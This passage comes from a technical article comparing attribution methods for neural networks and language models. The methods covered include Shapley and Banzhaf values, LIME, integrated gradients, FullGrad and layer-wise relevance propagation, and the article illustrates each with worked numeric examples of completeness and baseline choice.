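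The sum of leave-one-out scores can also be too low. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both. When a review has both, removing either word changes nothing, so each scores 0, although together they account for the entire output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, give a similar example and note that Shapley values would give both features the same nonzero score. Each word adds 1 by itself, and their interaction is −1 because the second word adds nothing. Leave-one-out again counts the interaction twice, once in each word's score, so the scores sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

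Leave-one-out is still the right score for someone who wants to know how far the output score would drop without a given token. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lists as a possible requirement that each token's attribution score equal this drop. For the three-token function, no scores can satisfy both this requirement and completeness, because the drops add up to 20 and completeness requires the scores to add up to 8.

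The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. Like the Shapley value, it averages marginal gains, but it gives every subset of the other features the same weight. Token 1 has gains of 2, 2, 2 and 8, which average 3.5. Tokens 2 and 3 each have gains of 0, 0, 0 and 6, which average 1.5. The three values sum to 6.5.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Each member's share of an interaction among k features |
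|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1/k |
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | all of it |
| Banzhaf | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1/2^(k−1) |

The Banzhaf shares of an interaction add up to all of it for two features, three quarters of it for three, and half of it for four. The Banzhaf value therefore leaves most of an interaction among many words unattributed.

*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) defends the Banzhaf value although it lacks completeness. Completeness is necessary when people divide costs, because the shares must cover the bill, but researchers who measure voting power don't regard it as essential. The paper also questions why a feature's importance should depend on the order in which features arrive. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Shapley and Banzhaf values often rank features similarly, so the choice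 between them may matter less in practice than the axioms suggest, at least for rankings.

The Banzhaf value lacks completeness but has a property called 2-efficiency, which means that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. In the example, merging tokens 1 and 2 gives a feature that adds 2 without token 3 and 8 with it, so its score is the average, 5, which equals 3.5 + 1.5. Shapley values don't have this property in general. However, 2-efficiency only covers merging two features. Merging all three tokens gives a score of 8, while their separate scores add up to 6.5.

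### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in a paper called *Why Should I Trust You?* It approximates the model near one input with a linear formula and uses the coefficients as scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software does this:

1. It makes 5,000 copies of the text by default and deletes a random selection of words from each. If it deletes "good", it deletes every "good" in the text, so the feature is the distinct word and not one occurrence of it.
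2. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability of the class.
3. It gives more weight to copies that have lost fewer words.
4. It fits a constant plus one coefficient per word to the recorded probabilities.

LIME's coefficients don't necessarily add up to the model's score on the full text minus its score on the empty text. The regression minimizes the average error over the altered copies, so it can miss both scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words, so the rest get no attribution score.

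In the three-token example, every altered copy lacks at least one token, so the interaction never appears in the data. On those copies the function is just 2·x1, and the regression gives coefficients of 2, 0 and 0. Including the original text once would hardly change this, because there are thousands of altered copies. The problem is smaller in longer texts. With 100 words, many copies keep any given three, so their joint effect would appear in LIME's data.

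KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee show that their weights are the ones that make the regression return Shapley values, and criticize LIME's weights as heuristic. Mardaoui and Garreau also find no principled way to set LIME's bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls as words are removed. In one of their examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 but in favour of it above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. This is a more serious problem for users than a wrong sum, because the direction of a word's effect depends on a setting that few people will change.

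Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME gives sensible results for linear models and simple decision trees. LIME's scores can also expose a bad model even though they are incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. It showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

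### What it means to remove a word

All of these methods need an output score for a text with some words missing, and there are several ways to produce one.

The simplest way to remove words is to delete them and close the gap, which shortens the text and moves later words to new positions. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) compares this with keeping the positions and setting the missing words' embeddings to zero. Another option is to replace the words with a placeholder, either the unknown token or, in models trained to fill in blanks, the mask token. Most text generators have no mask token, but software can block the model's attention to a position instead.

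To avoid ungrammatical texts, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) uses a language model to propose likely replacements for the missing word and averages the classifier's output over them. This method, called resampling, keeps the text natural, but a word that is easy to predict from its context may get a low score because the replacement is often the same word or a synonym.

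The choice of replacement affects the total as well as the scores. With the unknown token, for example, v(∅) is the model's output on a text containing only unknown tokens, and that output may not be neutral. To see how much can change in the three-token function, suppose the replacement for token 1 keeps half of the token's effect, so that x1 is 0.5 instead of 0 when the token is missing. Alternatively, suppose the replacement for token 3 is a synonym, so that x3 is always 1.

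| Replacement | Score with nothing present | Total to divide | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral for all tokens | 0 | 8 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Keeps half of token 1's effect | 1 | 7 | 2, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Synonym for token 3 | 0 | 8 | 5, 3, 0 |

All three sets of scores are complete. In the second row, token 1 falls from the highest score to the lowest, although the model and the text are the same. In the third row, the total doesn't change, so comparing totals would not show that the scores measure something different.

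Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that no rule for dividing the total can fix a poorly chosen value function, but researchers disagree about which value function is best. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, unlike Janzing and colleagues, argue for replacing removed features with values that are plausible given the remaining ones, because they consider this the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. For text, resampling is close to their recommendation.

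Some evidence suggests that the choice matters less for comparing methods. To test how faithful an explanation is, *SyntaxShap* (2024) removes the tokens that the explanation ranks as unimportant, either by blocking attention to them or by replacing them with random tokens. The two approaches gave similar results for the language model Mistral 7B. For the older GPT-2, random tokens made explanations look slightly less faithful. The relative performance of the attribution methods was the same either way. This experiment compares only two kinds of removal, and it changes how the explanations are tested rather than how the methods compute their scores.

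### Complete scores for a different total

A method can also be complete for a quantity other than the model's output. Attention flow treats a transformer as a network of pipes, where each position in each layer is a junction and the attention weight between two positions is the capacity of the pipe between them. It finds the largest possible flow between the output and the input tokens, and scores each token by the flow that passes through it.

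Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that these scores are Shapley values, and therefore complete, if the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They acknowledge that the result holds only for this payoff, which they describe as reflecting the model's confidence. But if the flow runs from a single output position, the total is always 1, because the attention weights at each position add up to 1. The scores then have the same sum whether the model's confidence is 51% or 99%.

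The proof is also flawed, because it assumes that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Two tokens can each send 0.5 to a junction that can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone delivers 0.5, and so do both together, which means that what one token adds depends on whether the other is present.

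Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, add that the largest flow is often not unique. In this example, any split of the 0.5 between the two tokens is equally valid. They use a penalty term to select a single solution and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. These scores still divide up a flow rather than the output score.

Metzger and colleagues repair the result differently. They calculate a separate flow for each token and define the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of their flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues call this trivial. The same definition makes any list of numbers Shapley values. For example, the leave-one-out scores of 8, 6 and 6 are Shapley values, and complete, if the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of their scores, which is 20 for all three.

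## Gradients: from sensitivity to shares of the output

Methods that remove tokens have to run the model again for every altered text. Anyone who has the model's weights can instead compute the derivative of the output score with respect to every input number in one forward pass and one backward pass (backpropagation), however many tokens the text has.

The derivative is a sensitivity score, which describes only how the output responds to small changes around the input. The contribution scores in a complete attribution divide up the whole change in the output from the baseline.

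A feature's gradient can be very different from its share of the output. The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1, which is called saturation. At x = 1 its derivative is 5·e^(−5), or about 0.034. But moving x from a baseline of 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993. Because x is the only feature, a complete method has to attribute the whole increase to x, and that is about 29 times the gradient.

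Much the same happens when the output score is a probability and the classifier is already certain. When the three-token function gives a logit difference of 8, the probability of "positive" is 0.9997. Each derivative of the probability is then only about 0.0003 times the matching derivative of the logit difference, so the words that made the classifier certain have gradients close to 0.

### Saliency maps and SmoothGrad

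Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use gradients to make heatmaps, which they call saliency maps, for image classifiers. They start from a linear model, w·x + b, where a large weight means that a feature matters. Near a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. They ignore b and take the absolute value of each derivative. A pixel with three colour values gets the largest of its three absolute derivatives. They interpret the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most.

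These scores need not add up to the output, but they carry information about what the network uses. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps from a network that had never been trained on object locations to help draw boxes around objects. A separate program started from the highest-scoring pixels in each map and used colour to find the rest of the object. In a 2013 competition, the boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry.

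Saliency maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy is to average the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

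(1/n) · [∇f(x + ε1) + ... + ∇f(x + εn)]

where ∇f is the gradient and each ε is a fresh sample of noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged all this by eye, because there was no ground truth to compare the maps with.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so its result is still a sensitivity score. Averaging helps with noise in the scores but does very little about saturation. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, adding 15% noise to the input raises the average gradient only from 0.034 to about 0.045, because nearly all the noisy copies are still on the flat part of the curve.

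### Gradient × input and Euler's theorem

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value. Smilkov and colleagues point out that this makes sense for a linear model, where weight times value is exactly what a feature adds to the output. They also note that if black pixels have the value 0, their product is always 0, so the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

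Gradient × input is still used for language models. *ABLE* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, where the output score is the log-probability of an answer option. Each token of the question gets the dot product of its embedding and its gradient, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. *ABLE* uses this method partly because it takes little computation, needing only one forward and one backward pass.

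An 18th-century theorem by Leonhard Euler gives a condition for the products to add up to the output. Suppose that multiplying every input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^k:

f(αx) = α^k · f(x)

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree k. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α = 1 gives

x1·∂f/∂x1 + ... + xn·∂f/∂xn = k·f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so the scores add up to k times the output. With a baseline of zero, they are complete if k = 1.

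ReLU networks without bias terms have degree 1. If a layer's input doubles, so do its weighted sums and their ReLU outputs, which are the next layer's input. A bias term breaks this pattern because it doesn't change with the input. Transformers don't have degree 1 even without bias terms, partly because their normalisation layers scale a doubled input back down.

Euler's theorem also explains the total of 20 for the three tokens. In f = 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3, the first term has degree 1 and the interaction has degree 3, so gradient × input counts the interaction three times, giving 2 + 3·6 = 20. The derivatives at (1, 1, 1) are 2 + 6 = 8 for token 1 and 6 for each of the others. These scores equal the leave-one-out scores because f is linear in each token when the other two are fixed, so the slope at the input equals the drop in f when the token goes from 1 to 0. Real networks are not linear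 in each token, so the two methods give different scores.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, propose building networks without bias terms so that they meet the condition. They wanted attributions fast enough to compute at every training step, so that training could penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. They report that removing the bias terms reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried. Building a network this way isn't an option for someone who has to explain an existing model.

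### Integrated gradients

Gradient × input fails under saturation because it uses only the slope at the input. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

ai = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the formula multiplies it by how far the feature moved. For 1 − e^(−5x), the derivative falls from 5 at the baseline to 0.034 at the input. Its average is 0.993, so x gets a score of 0.993.

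The proof of completeness follows the output score along the line. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = (x1 − x′1)·∂f/∂x1 + ... + (xn − x′n)·∂f/∂xn

with every derivative taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives a1 + ... + an, by the definition of the scores. Integrating the left side gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′).

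For the three-token example, the line runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so all three tokens have the same value α at each point. The derivative for token 1 is 2 + 6α², and the average of 6α² between 0 and 1 is 2, so token 1 scores 4. The derivatives for tokens 2 and 3 are both 6α², so each scores 2. The three scores add to 8. Gradient × input overshoots because it applies the slopes at the end of the line (8, 6 and 6) to the whole distance.

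Hesse and colleagues prove that for a function of degree k ≥ 1, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input divided by k. The interaction has degree 3, so dividing each token's 6 by 3 gives 2. Token 1 also gets the 2 from the first term, which has degree 1.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because no token is raised to a higher power. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, which is why x1·x2² gave 1/3 and 2/3. They consider this fairer than the equal split of Shapley values. In x1^100·x2, with a zero baseline, x1 gets 100/101 of the output because it enters the product 100 times.

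The minimum of two features is harder to judge. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), min(x1, x2) rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to x1, because x1 is the smaller feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

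*GrAInS* (2025) provides some evidence that integrated gradients improves on plain gradients in practice. It uses attribution to find influential tokens and then steers a model's behaviour with them. It finds integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, both for text-only models and for models that also take images. The comparison covers only one application, though, and doesn't test whether the scores are correct as shares of the output.

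### What singles out integrated gradients

The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth path, so the choice of a straight line needs some other justification.

Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed their original argument from economics, where a theorem describes the fair ways to share the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when somebody asks for more and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks can violate both assumptions, since their outputs can fall and attributions can be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that without these restrictions, paths on which a feature's value reverses direction also satisfy the axioms. The symmetry axiom also had a gap, because it applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others.

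Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four corrected sets of conditions:

| Methods considered | Conditions that only integrated gradients meets |
|---|---|
| methods that follow a single path on which no feature reverses direction | symmetry; scores don't depend on the units of a feature |
| all methods with a single baseline | completeness; linearity; no negative scores if the output never falls on the way to the input; scores don't depend on units; proportionality |
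| all methods with a single baseline | completeness; linearity; dummy axiom; symmetric monotonicity |
| all methods with a single baseline, for very smooth functions only | products of powers divide by exponent; scores for better and better polynomial approximations approach the scores for the function itself |

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at the input (1, 2), the output is 27, so the scores must be 9 and 18. Integrated gradients gives these scores, while the Shapley values are 10 and 17.

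Symmetric monotonicity compares slopes. If a feature's slope is never greater than another feature's slope anywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change can't be greater either. This also applies to features of two different models. In (x1 + x2)³ the two slopes are always equal, so each unit has to earn the same amount, which again gives 9 and 18. (For ReLU networks, whose slopes don't exist everywhere, the condition needs a slightly different wording.)

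The appeal of these conditions depends on what the features are. If x1 and x2 are dollars from two investors, every dollar should earn the same return. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. It seems even less natural for text, where the features are embedding dimensions and their sum has no obvious meaning. The characterizations are correct, but they don't give someone who works with text much reason to prefer integrated gradients over Shapley values. A better reason is probably that integrated gradients take less computation.

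### Choosing a baseline and a path

Saturation makes the scores very sensitive to the baseline. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 reduces the score from 0.993 to 0.075, although both scores are complete. The score drops this much because most of the function's rise happens before x = 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output score is close to 0, so that the attributions divide up roughly the whole output. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. A picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change can score 0 for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect that change.

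It is not clear which baseline input contains no signal for a language model. Bau Lab's course page on attribution, *Week 7*, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a good case for mask tokens in diffusion language models. These models learn to fill in masked tokens at any position, so training teaches them to treat the mask as an absence of information. Models that generate text from left to right never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding that way, so most current models have no baseline with this justification. Readers need to know which baseline a heatmap uses.

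The path raises a similar problem. The point halfway between the zero embedding and the embedding of "boring" is not the embedding of any word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example in which integrated gradients assigned disproportionately large scores to tokens early in the prompt and obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most. It traces the distortion to the part of the line near the baseline, where the inputs are unlike anything in the training data and the gradients are large enough to dominate the integral. One example can't show how common this distortion is, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that particular prompt.

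One alternative is a path that stays close to the embeddings of real words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a method that uses such a path, discretized integrated gradients. It keeps completeness but requires a lot of computation because it has to search for nearby words.

A path can also change one token at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. Doing this in reading order gives 2, 0 and 6 again, and averaging over all orders gives the Shapley values. With a fixed baseline, Shapley values are therefore also an average over paths, but these paths run along the edges of a box, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the edge paths pass through mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike any training data. The *Jacobian Scopes* example suggests that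 the straight line has the same problem.

### How many steps are enough?

Software can't compute the integral exactly. It divides the line into m steps, calculates the gradient at the end of each, and averages the m gradients. With a zero baseline and m = 1, the only gradient is the one at the input, so the method reduces to gradient × input. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the estimate improves as follows:

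| Steps | Estimated score | Error relative to 0.993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.766 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.969 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 0.8% |

Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 roughly halves the error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured the same pattern for a related method on synthetic data with 100 features.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a general limit on the error in the total, L·D²/(2m), where D is the distance between the baseline and the input and L measures how quickly the gradient can change along the line. In the example, L is 25 and D is 1, so the limit for m = 100 steps is 0.125, about five times the actual error. Calculating the gradient in the middle of each step is more accurate. Ten steps then give a total of 0.983, which is about as accurate as using 250 steps with the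 gradient at the end.

Nobody knows L for a large language model, so in practice users check completeness directly. They add up the scores, compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increase m if the gap is too large. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the error in the numerical integral of the total.

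The errors in individual scores can still cancel. The function e^(−5·x2) − e^(−5·x1) is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). With one step, integrated gradients gives scores of 0.034 and −0.034, which add up to the correct total of 0, but the correct scores are 0.993 and −0.993. A gap of 0 is necessary for all the scores to be accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that any single score is.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, adds a second test, which measures the correlation between the attributions calculated with m steps and those calculated with 2m. The test is useful, but correlation is unaffected by the overall size of the scores. In the example, two steps give 0.222 and −0.222, which correlate perfectly with 0.034 and −0.034. Comparing the scores directly would reveal the difference in size.

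Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Recent work on language models uses step counts at the upper end of these ranges. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the gap barely changed after about 500 steps. A Qwen model converged more slowly and less steadily, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. A step count that works for one model may therefore not work for another, and although one gradient takes little compute, the method may need 1,000 of them.

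### Averaging over baselines

Expected gradients reduces the dependence on any one baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many, such as texts drawn from the training data. The score of feature i is the average of

(xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

over random baselines x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. The scores add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the baselines.

Suppose half the baselines for the three-token example are (0, 0, 0) and the other half are (1, 0, 0). With (0, 0, 0), the scores are 4, 2 and 2. With (1, 0, 0), token 1 doesn't change, so it gets 0 and the others get 3 each. The averages are 2, 2.5 and 2.5. Token 1's score falls from 4 to 2 because half the baselines already contain it. The averages add up to 7, which is the output of 8 minus the mean baseline output of 1.

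The software can draw a new baseline and a new α for every gradient, so it doesn't have to compute a full integral for each baseline. But Hesse and colleagues note that a single draw doesn't satisfy completeness. With the zero baseline and α = 0.5, the scores are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to only 6.5. The user can take the gap between an estimate's sum and the right total as a sign to keep sampling. A Shapley estimate from a single order gives no such sign, because its total is always right.

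Accuracy can require many gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 reference prompts as baselines for a language model. It needed 512 points on the line for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier calculations and checks.

### FullGrad and the missing bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, restore the sum without a baseline or a path. In a ReLU network, bias terms are what prevent gradient × input from adding up to the output. If both the inputs and all the bias terms double, the output doubles too, so the network has degree 1 in the two together. Euler's theorem then gives

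f(x) = (sum of input × gradient) + (sum of bias term × its gradient)

The second sum has one entry for each bias in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret call this decomposition full-gradients and the heatmap they make from it FullGrad.

Full-gradients scores add up to the output, but the input may still get a score of 0. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x a score of 1, while full-gradients gives x a score of 0 and assigns the whole output to the first of the two bias terms. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as an advantage because the result doesn't depend on a baseline. But someone who wants to know which words led to a classification may find that credit goes to the model's bias terms instead of the text.

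For networks with other activation functions, the implicit bias is the part of the output that the input gradients don't account for. For example, if the function is 1 − e^(−5x) and x = 1, x gets 0.034 and the implicit bias gets the remaining 0.960. Completeness then holds by definition, so it isn't evidence that the scores are useful.

The paper also contains an impossibility result about methods that score only the input features. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function, w·x + b, within each one. Weak dependence requires the scores to depend only on that region's w and b, so they must be the same for every input in the region. Gradients satisfy this because they equal w throughout the region.

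The usual form of completeness conflicts with weak dependence even for f(x) = x. With a zero baseline, the score has to be 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, but both inputs are in the same region. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a much looser definition of completeness, which requires only that some fixed formula can recover the output from the scores and the input, even if the scores don't add up to the output. For f(x) = w·x, plain gradients are complete in this sense, because the formula can multiply each gradient by its input and add up the products.

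Even this looser version conflicts with weak dependence in general. With D features, a region has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one bias term) but only D scores, so two different linear functions must produce the same scores. The formula is given the same information for both, so it must return the same output for both at every input in the region. This is a contradiction, because two different linear functions can't agree throughout a region.

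This proof works only if the scores change continuously with the weights and the bias, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't mention. Otherwise a method could encode the bias in one of the scores, for example by interleaving the bias's decimal digits with those of a weight. Nobody would want such a method, so the result still holds for any sensible one. The paper also notes that the conflict doesn't arise in networks without bias terms, or when the input and the baseline are in the same region.

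Their example of the practical consequences is a function whose slopes are 1 for x1 and 3 for x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3 and 1 when both are greater than 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

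Srinivas and Fleuret find it counterintuitive that the ranking changes while the slopes don't. It would be for sensitivity scores, but it seems right for contribution scores, because x2 contributed more on the first part of the path and x1 more on the rest. Weak dependence is a reasonable requirement for sensitivity scores, but there is no reason to impose it on shares of the output. If f(x) = 3x, for example, the contribution of x should double when x doubles, which weak dependence rules out.

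Turning full-gradients into a heatmap loses the exact sum again. Srinivas and Fleuret make heatmaps for image networks, where a typical layer applies each bias term at every position, so each term's scores form a map. They take absolute values, rescale each map to between 0 and 1, and add the maps. The heatmaps did better than integrated gradients and SmoothGrad in a test that removes the least important pixels and measures how much the output changes. They did poorly at finding which pixels to remove to turn an 8 into a 3, because that requires knowing whether a pixel counts for or against a digit.

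The same approach is harder to justify for text. A bias term in a transformer acts at every token position, so its score at each position could go to the token there. But after the first attention block, that position also contains information from other tokens, and the bias score does not show which token it belongs to.

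## Relevance propagation and the difficulty of transformers

Integrated gradients can need hundreds of gradients because each one describes the network only near a single point. Propagation methods need only one backward pass, and they use a different rule where the gradient would be misleading. Each layer divides the amount it receives from the layer above among its inputs, until the shares reach the tokens. If every layer passes on all that it receives, a property called conservation, the token scores are complete.

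### Two rules for passing a score backwards

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two runs. In a weighted sum, an input that changes by Δx and has weight w contributes w·Δx to the change in the sum. Bias terms cancel because they are the same in both runs. For an activation function that turns z into y, DeepLIFT's rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio Δy/Δz.

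The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the difference. It is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0. As x goes from the baseline of 0 to the input of 2, the inner sum 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and its ReLU falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the ReLU's change to the sum's change is 1/2. Multiplying this ratio by the two weights of −1 and by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. As the input approaches the baseline, the ratio approaches the derivative, and Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's scores then converge to those of integrated gradients.

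Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back the output score itself, so it needs no baseline. Its developers call the amount that each neuron receives its relevance. They designed LRP for image classifiers in 2015, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to a transformer to score attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the basic rule for a layer that computes zj = Σi xi·wij + bj:

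Ri = Σj [xi·wij / (zj + ε·sign(zj))] · Rj

Here Rj is the relevance of output neuron j, Ri is the relevance of input i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each output neuron divides its relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each added to its value.

Take a layer with inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 and two neurons, A = x1 + 2·x2 = 4 and B = 2·x1 − x2 = 3. The output score is 2A + B = 11, so A has a relevance of 8 and B has 3. Adding a bias of 2 to A raises A to 6, its relevance to 12 and the output score to 15. With ε close to 0, the rule gives these shares:

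| Recipient | From A, no bias | From A, bias of 2 | From B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Bias term | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 12 | 3 |

Without the bias, x1 gets 8 and x2 gets 3, which add up to the output score of 11. With the bias, the inputs still get 8 and 3, but the output score is 15, and the bias term absorbs the other 4.

These are also the gradient × input scores. In ReLU networks the two methods always agree when ε is negligible, but they differ for other activation functions. LRP passes a neuron's whole relevance back through its activation function, since the function has only one input. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, LRP gives x the function's full output, 0.993, while gradient × input gives it 0.034.

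### Why transformers lose the total

Attention weights can't replace these methods, because they add up to 1 at each position whatever the output score is. They are also the same whether the score being explained is the logit of "positive" or of "negative". In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason not to use them as explanations. A weight is only the proportion of a token's value vector (the list of numbers that attention copies from it) that goes to another position. If the value vector is all zeros, the token contributes nothing even with a weight of 0.9.

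Translation offers a way to check this, because people can mark which source word each translated word comes from. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) reports that matching words by attention weight gave an error rate of 48.6% for one German-English model. Matching them by how much each source word changed the logit of the translated word lowered it to 26.0%.

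Gradient × input uses the output score, but it fails at the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers at each position to a standard size. Multiplying the input of such a layer by any positive number leaves its output unchanged, so the layer is homogeneous of degree 0. By Euler's theorem, the gradient × input scores then add up to zero, whatever the output is.

For example, suppose a layer divides two numbers by the length of the vector they form. The input (3, 4) has length 5, so the output is (0.6, 0.8). The score to explain is the first output, whose derivatives with respect to the two inputs are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 instead of 0.6.

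Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so a small fraction of the score passes through. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that this fraction is ε/(ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10^(−6), that is about one millionth. The total for a whole transformer need not be near 0, because each block adds its result to its input, which lets part of the score bypass the block's normalisation layer. But the total no longer has any fixed relation to the output score.

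Attention causes a different mismatch. Its output is a sum of weights times values, and both depend on the tokens. Gradient × input counts each product of two factors twice, just as it counted the three-token interaction three times. The softmax that produces the weights then changes the total again. Ali and colleagues show that, if the numbers involved have a mean of 0, the total changes by twice the covariance between the attention scores (the softmax's inputs) and the token values, weighted by how strongly the output reacts. This covariance is unlikely to be 0, because the model computes the scores from the same tokens.

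### Treating parts of the model as constants

Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass. In the example, the normalisation layer becomes a simple division by 5, so the first input gets all of the 0.6 and the second gets nothing. In an attention block, only the values receive relevance. The fix takes a few lines of code to stop the software from differentiating through these quantities, and gradient × input then computes the relevance. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

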